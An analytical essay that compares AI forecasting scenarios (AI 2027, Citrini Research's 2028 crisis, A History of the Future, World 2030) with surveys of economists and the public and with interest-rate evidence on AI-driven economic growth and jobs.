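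Always choosing the most likely next step also makes a story move too fast. Suppose there are five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of taking 4 months and a 30 percent chance of taking 16. A writer who picks the more likely outcome every time gets a 20-month story. But the chance of avoiding every delay is only 17 percent (0.7^5), the median time is 32 months, and the average is 38. This is roughly what happened with *AI 2027*. When it came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding was 2030.

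A story's main claim can still be much more probable than the whole story. For example, AI research could accelerate before the economy changes, whether or not anyone steals a model in February 2027.

### The months before superintelligence in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American laboratory is ahead. By late 2026 its AI has taken some jobs and created others. Junior software engineers struggle to find work because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage teams of AIs make a lot of money. The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year. Ten thousand people in Washington protest against AI.

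AI 2027 is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model that lets it improve its algorithms three times as fast, and it keeps the model for its own research. By March a successor can do all the company's coding. The public sees nothing comparable until July, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version and announces that it has achieved AGI. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. The government offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and concentrates on beating China.

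In October, somebody leaks a memo about the newest model to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and one in five Americans calls AI the country's most important problem. The White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company, and superintelligence arrives in December.

None of this requires much economic growth, so in Christiano's terms it is a fast takeoff. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, about 0.1 percent of US GDP. The company uses its AI to speed up its own research, so it needs chips, electricity and patient investors, but it doesn't need hospitals or law firms to adopt the AI. Even if AI doubled US growth from 2 to 4 percent in 2027, the economy would be only 2 percent larger in December than it would have been without AI. Employment would have little time to change either. If a firm stopped hiring office workers in July and they left at the normal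 rate, it would have about 3 percent fewer of them by the end of the year.

Several of the story's details for 2026 look good in December:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2026 | $55 billion | Anthropic was approaching $45 billion in early May |
| Leading company's value in 2026 | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December |
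| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | Rarely more than a few months |
| Junior programmers | Job market in turmoil | Fewer young people employed in exposed occupations |
| Companies that ask for a slowdown | Those that have fallen behind, in July 2027 | The leading ones, in September 2026 |

The last row matters most for the rest of the story. OpenBrain races on partly because it is far ahead of its American rivals and has the president's support. In the real world, several companies are close together, and their leaders have publicly asked for help in slowing down. They may not slow down much, but *AI 2027* includes no such request at this stage.

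### How the authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast events were moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, which is a pace of roughly a third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was much slower than expected. The AI Futures Project had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

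Overall, they put the pace at about 65 percent of the story's. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65 percent depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They raised their own estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, also gives each prediction a status such as "ahead" or "behind", but it uses the group's own grades as one of its reference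 points.

These are good results for a story this specific, but they mostly test the part that was easiest to write. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were based largely on extending existing trends in a straight line, and the scenario itself describes everything after that as much more uncertain. The claims that matter most, about what happens once AI does most AI research, are all set in 2027.

### The model behind the dates

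The AI Futures Project also forecasts with equations. Its AI Futures Model, published at the end of December 2025, divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researchers. In the third, it improves itself without people. The model extends METR's measurements of the longest programming tasks AI can complete, while Davidson's model and GATE start from the computation AI needs.

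At first the new model pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years compared with the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group then spent 2026 moving its dates forward again. These are its medians for an automated coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
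| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of this change came from new data and some from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI could automate coding once it completed 80 percent of tasks that take a person three years. In April, he and his colleagues reported that he had cut the three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the whole change.

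In August the group added a method that doesn't need such a guess about task length. It starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The time until coding is fully automated is then

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to full automation and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

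The result is sensitive to *D* and *u*, and both are hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029.

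In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. This was ahead of all of these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's estimates had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

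When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simpler methods deserve at least as much weight, because a model that predicted the present so poorly is a doubtful guide to next year. The new figure is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and if AI caused 80 percent of it, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

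### Citrini's crisis of 2028

In *AI 2027*, people are in danger of losing control of AI before most of them lose their jobs. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, from the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes an economic collapse without superintelligence. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, according to Brady (2026). They published it on 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

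The story is written as a memo from June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. The trouble started with business software. Once AI could build a rough copy of an expensive program in weeks, customers threatened to do so unless they got discounts. Software companies that charge for each user also lost money whenever their customers laid off staff. The software companies responded by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

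The same thing then happens in other industries. By 2027 AI agents do much of people's shopping and compare every price, which squeezes delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and credit card companies. Office workers who lose their jobs spend less. Companies with falling sales protect their profits by replacing more people with AI, which reduces spending again. In mid-2027 software companies start to default on loans from private lenders, and the stock market crashes in November. Lenders begin to worry about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because many borrowers with excellent credit no longer have the salaries their loans depended on.

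In an ordinary recession, companies eventually cut investment and borrowing gets cheaper, which helps the economy recover. Citrini Research argues that a downturn driven by AI would not correct itself this way, because a company can spend more on AI while cutting its total costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

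The essay came out on a Sunday, and share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. New American tariffs took effect the same week and may also have contributed. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) explained that investors were already worried because they didn't know whether savings from AI justified very high share prices or would destroy the consumer demand on which profits depend.

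The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's view that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. One of these is that GDP is a sum of spending. Citrini Research describes "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But a product nobody buys can add to GDP only as unsold stock, and companies soon stop making things they can't sell. GDP therefore can't keep growing for long while demand collapses.

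In Citrini's own example, workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company has $15 million left for its owners or for price cuts. Suppose the workers would have spent $27 million of their wages. If the AI suppliers spend everything they receive on chips, electricity and staff, and the owners receive the other $15 million and spend a third of it, total spending is $20 million. Spending still falls by $7 million, but that is much less than the lost wages. Price cuts would shrink the shortfall further. When an AI agent saves someone $3 on a delivery, the app loses $3 that the customer can spend elsewhere.

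The essay also plays down the ways policy could slow the loop. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, and the government could pay 10 million newly unemployed people $30,000 a year for less than 1 percent of GDP. That help might arrive months late, but it could still stop the spiral.

The financial part of the story is more convincing, because it doesn't require total income to fall. Nvidia's profits don't help a struggling software company repay its loan or a dismissed manager pay her mortgage. If AI moves income away from heavily indebted companies and households, lenders could suffer large losses while the economy as a whole gets richer.

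Some of the story's early signs have appeared. Output is growing quickly while employment is flat and real pay is falling. But unemployment is still only 4 percent, and consumers haven't stopped spending. Bond yields in the story start to fall in October 2026 because investors expect weak demand, whereas most economists actually expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. For unemployment to reach the story's 10.2 percent by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by more than 500,000 a month from now on.

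### Stories in which institutions slow things down

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, a three-part story from early 2025, covers a much longer period. AI improves quickly, and by about 2028 most competent organisations have stopped hiring technical staff. But in the early 2030s people still run companies and governments, because AI is no better than they are at long projects whose success is hard to define. Growth is only about 5 percent a year, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. After 2028 AI does AI research at unprecedented speed, yet few people notice further improvements, because hardly anything is still limited by a lack of intelligence.

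In this story, political culture limits what the American and Chinese governments do with AI. American leaders see themselves as defenders of freedom, and Chinese leaders see themselves as guardians of a civilisation.

Kokotajlo admired the story but thought that progress in it slowed around 2030 for no clear reason. He asked why AI companies would still have failed to teach their systems to manage long projects, and he expected superintelligence to produce a fast-growing robot economy within a year or two. The first objection is hard to answer after the progress of 2026. The second depends on robots and factories improving as fast as software, for which there is much less evidence.

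Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030* is closer to a game than a story. It divides the American economy into nine groups, including AI companies, large employers, insurers, electricity companies, workers and the Federal Reserve. Every six months from late 2026, each group chooses what to do without seeing the others' choices, and a referee works out the result using fixed accounting rules. The game has three versions: one with no shocks, one with a credit crisis in 2028, and one in which insurers and courts agree in 2028 to accept computer-checked proofs that AI's work on software is safe.

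In every version, hiring for entry-level office jobs falls by about 40 percent, business software priced per user loses half to two thirds of its value, and growth in 2030 is between 2 and 3 percent. Some results are surprising because of how groups react to one another. When insurers require a person to approve code that AI writes, employers send the approval work to India and Latin America instead of hiring graduates. Technology shares end up higher after a credit crisis than with no shock, because the crisis clears out bad loans at once instead of letting them drag on for years.

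Three runs with the same starting point and rules are little evidence that a result is inevitable. One of the main findings of *World 2030* follows almost directly from its assumption that digital goods are 5 percent of what consumers buy. Even if their prices fall by 4 percent a year, inflation is only 0.2 percentage points lower. The finding about insurers is more useful, since several American states have passed laws that require human judgement without saying where the human has to be.

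### What moves first

| Story | What moves first | Growth before AGI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Capabilities, inside one company | Too little time for much change | Programmers suffer first |
| Citrini Research | Jobs | Fast, then a crash | 10.2% unemployment by June 2028 |
| *A History of the Future* | Capabilities, with institutions far behind | About 5% a year in the early 2030s | Technical hiring stops by about 2028 |
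| *World 2030* | Software prices and hiring | 2–3% in 2030 | Entry-level office hiring falls by about 40% |

In all four stories, starting an office career gets harder. This is the best-supported effect of AI on jobs so far, but it does little to show which story is right because they all include it. The order of other events is more informative. AI research has accelerated sharply while unemployment has stayed low, which fits *AI 2027* better than Citrini's crisis. But *A History of the Future* also begins with rapid progress in AI, and we could clearly tell it apart from *AI 2027* only if AI became excellent at research but still couldn't run a long project.

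In each of these scenarios, the political response comes after the disruption has begun. In *AI 2027* the backlash comes in October 2027, after a leak, and in Citrini's crisis the government is still considering its response after the market has crashed. In the real world, company leaders' calls for a slowdown and the school bans came before AI had displaced many workers, though these may prove minor if Congress doesn't act. If governments impose a long slowdown before AI can do research on its own, the dates in *AI 2027* will be wrong for a reason that has little to do with its forecasts of the technology.

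## What economists, forecasters, the public and markets expect

A scenario usually reflects the judgement of only a few people. Surveys show what larger groups expect and how much they disagree. In the most detailed survey on AI and the economy, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour to complete it.

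Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from a list of the best-known people in the field. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of economists who rarely replied, such as experienced Americans. This lowered one growth forecast for 2050 from 4 to 3.5 percent.

### Three levels of AI in 2030

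The survey describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technologies | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
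| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do it as fast as people in any American home | Do it faster than most people in any home, and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Also drive off-road, and are far safer than people |

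An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but firms don't have to be using it. The rapid scenario comes close to AGI and adds robots that can do most physical work.

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. The other groups gave the rapid scenario between 13 and 18 percent.

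### Growth, work and wealth

These are the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The overall forecasts account for how likely each scenario is, while the others assume AI reaches the rapid level by the end of 2030.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
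| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share, businesses outside farming | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Growth of 2.5 percent is slightly optimistic by official standards. Eight of nine other forecasts for the same years were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8 percent. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts 3 percent a year over the 11-year federal budget period.

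The rapid scenario would change the economy much more, but Karger and colleagues point out that each change has a precedent. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. By 2050, about 10 million fewer people would be working or looking for work than if AI progressed slowly. AI experts expected growth of 5.3 percent in 2050 in this scenario, and no group's median forecast was close to 30 percent.

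The growth forecasts for 2030 are averages for 2025 to 2029, but the rapid AI scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, so the forecasts end too early to capture its effect. The 3.3 percent is therefore a forecast of growth in the years leading up to something like AGI. Growth was probably close to 2 percent in 2025 and 2026, so it would have to be about 4 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach that average.

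Economists were also much less certain about a world with rapid progress, and many think it could be more extreme than the medians suggest. Their typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 in that scenario was 1 to 7 percent. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts, they found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force.

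### Why economists expect so little growth

The most common reason economists gave was slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. Some also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Others cited the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for the growth forecast for 2030, when economists expect people to use generative AI in only a quarter of their working hours even if progress is rapid. It is much less convincing for 2050, because by then AI would have been better than people at most cognitive and physical work for twenty years, and people would be using it in most of their working hours. Something else, such as scarce energy or a preference for human services, would have to hold growth to 3.5 percent.

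Economists may also have expected much faster growth between the two periods the survey asked about, 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. One who expected a burst of 10 percent growth in the 2030s had no way to report it. Karger and colleagues also suspect that some respondents stayed too close to past growth because the questionnaire showed a chart of it next to each question.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

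Cunningham collected published predictions and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks most forecasters would agree on how extremely capable AI would affect growth, but some don't expect it to arrive soon. If he is right, better evidence about AI's abilities should settle most of the argument.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring where the variation in forecasts comes from. Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. From these the researchers estimated a full range of outcomes for each economist, then combined the ranges. They divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts:

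| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

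Most of the variation in economists' expectations comes from the uncertainty that individual economists report. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about AI's effects.

A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But the typical economist expected rapid AI to add about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so this difference in probability changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Their forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

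This result depends on who took part. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress would bring 30 percent growth would change their growth forecast by almost four percentage points if they raised the probability of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent. Hardly anyone in the survey held that view. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when they combined the forecasts, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating. They treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario, which counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. That probably makes little difference, because economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

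The survey is strong evidence against Cunningham's claim that economists predict modest growth because they think AGI is decades away. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that something like AGI arrives by 2030, and their median growth forecast for 2050 was still 3.5 percent. The best defence of Cunningham's view is that some economists didn't fully accept the assumption. Respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would leave human bottlenecks in place. Cunningham could still be right about the wider dispute, which includes people at AI companies who expect far more growth than the typical respondent.

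### How much of the scenarios AI had reached by December 2026

Progress in 2026 looks much like that uneven combination. In software, AI has probably passed the slow scenario. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the length of programming task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. If the length has since kept doubling every three months, it is now about 15 hours, or two working days, which is still short of the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario.

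In research, AI has also passed the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves difficult problems. For example, unreleased Claude models found an attack on new encryption standards. But AI hasn't reached the rapid scenario, since even Fable 5.2 fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Self-driving cars still serve only limited areas, so they remain at the slow level. A 14 percent chance of reaching the rapid level by 2030 now looks too low for cognitive work alone, but it is easier to defend for the whole scenario, which includes a robot that can repair the plumbing in a stranger's house.

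Respondents to newer surveys expect more from AI but not much more growth. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel considered the same three scenarios and thought rapid progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had. But the median growth forecasts of the panel's economists for the rapid scenario were similar to the earlier ones, at 3 percent for 2030 and 4 percent for 2050. The panel's computer scientists expected 5 and 5.5 percent.

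In an earlier result from the same panel, respondents predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. If 23 percent choose rapid progress and 48 percent choose moderate, moderate is the most common choice. Reports had presented the 23 percent as the probability of the rapid scenario, and the organisers corrected their wording. The figure can't be compared with the economists' 14 percent.

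By spring, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being as important by 2040 as the top technology of a century, such as electricity, and another 35 percent chance of being even more important. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Yet *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public surveyed that spring thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like 2026. The two answers are compatible if people expect most of the change to come in the 2030s.

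### What American adults expect

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI itself, because few people have a considered opinion about GDP growth in 2030 but many have used a chatbot at work. They then used their economic model to work out what the answers implied.

Adults in one survey estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. About a quarter thought it could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to be able to run a small online business profitably without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Forty percent said AI would never make such a discovery.

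The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and someone who lost a job to AI to need about eight months to find one in a new occupation. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher at the start of 2030 than without AI, and growth of 5.3 percent over the preceding year. This is close to the researchers' "substantial" scenario, though the middle half of growth results ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

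A GDP gain of that size equals about 3.7 percent growth a year from 2025 to 2029. But the median forecast was 2.4 percent when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth in those years. Some of the difference may be because AI improved quickly between the two surveys. More of it probably comes from the model, which assumes that investors supply a great deal of extra capital. People can believe that AI will do most office tasks without having a view on where that capital will come from.

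The answers about AI may also be too optimistic. Office workers' answers to the list of tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but when asked about their own jobs, they said 27 percent. Using the lower figure in the simplified version of the model reduces the GDP gain from about 11 percent to 4 percent. People know their own jobs best, but they may also overlook how much of their work AI could do, so the true share could be anywhere between the two figures.

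### The range of growth forecasts

Published forecasts differ far more than the medians in these surveys. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports predictions that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists forecasts and what each implies for jobs, wages and computing power. Its estimates include 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs (2023) and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Karger and colleagues also cite an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points.

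The table shows how much each would change an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year:

| Forecast | Percentage points added per year | Economy after ten years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% larger |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% larger |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% larger |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | 31% larger |
| Amodei | 8–13 | 2.1–3.3 times as large |
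| Highest forecast in AI Frontiers | 30 | 13 times as large |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and leaves out growth from additional machines, the OECD's is for output per worker, and Amodei's comes from his suggestion that the whole economy could grow by 10 to 15 percent a year. But these differences in definition couldn't explain a gap this large.

Amodei has an obvious interest in high forecasts because they help Anthropic raise money. But the heads of AI companies have recently predicted progress in AI's capabilities better than superforecasters have. Nobody has yet tested how well they predict economic growth, and Amodei's forecast about jobs has fared poorly so far.

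### What interest rates show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be a better guide than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that uses real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect AI to make them ten times richer in 15 years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. If many people held either belief, savings would be scarce and real interest rates would be higher.

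The standard formula is roughly

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *p*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and *p* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. The number γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 11 percent, and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth raises it to 8 percent.

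Chow and his co-authors also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth. In early 2023, when they first made the argument, 30-year US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent after inflation. They concluded that markets didn't expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years.

The test is good at detecting certainty but poor at detecting a serious possibility. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or rise to 10 percent after the first decade. The same formula gives these rates for a 30-year bond:

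| Chance of 10 percent growth after the first decade | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20 percent chance of fast growth barely raises real interest rates, because bonds are worth most to investors if growth stays slow and they need the money. By 2025 the real rate on 30-year bonds had risen to about 2.5 percent. If AI were the only cause, a one-point rise would imply roughly a one in three chance of fast growth. But large government deficits and central banks' bond sales could also explain the increase.

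Investors in late 2026 are clearly not confident of explosive growth. If they were, real interest rates would be much higher. With inflation near its current 3.7 percent, a real rate of 8 percent would push mortgage rates to 12 percent or more and home building would collapse, whereas it fell only slightly in the third quarter. A smaller rise in rates would be hard to interpret, because AI companies are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, which can push rates up whether or not growth follows.

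The bond market could stay calm even if belief in AGI were widespread. The formula depends on the consumption of the people who buy bonds. If they expect AI to take their jobs while a few owners collect the gains, they have reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. They might also save to own some capital before their wages disappear, which would have the same effect.

Investors could also be wrong, and the few who know better may be unable to correct the price. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. The winnings might also be worth little by the time they arrived, as with MacAskill's bet against Moll.

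The same formula raises a problem for Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In their model, the return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent by 2030, while growth reaches 15.4 percent. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the link between growth and the return savers demand, and that including it could raise the return substantially. If people who expected to be much richer chose to spend more now, less money would be available for chips and data centres, which could delay the growth they expected.
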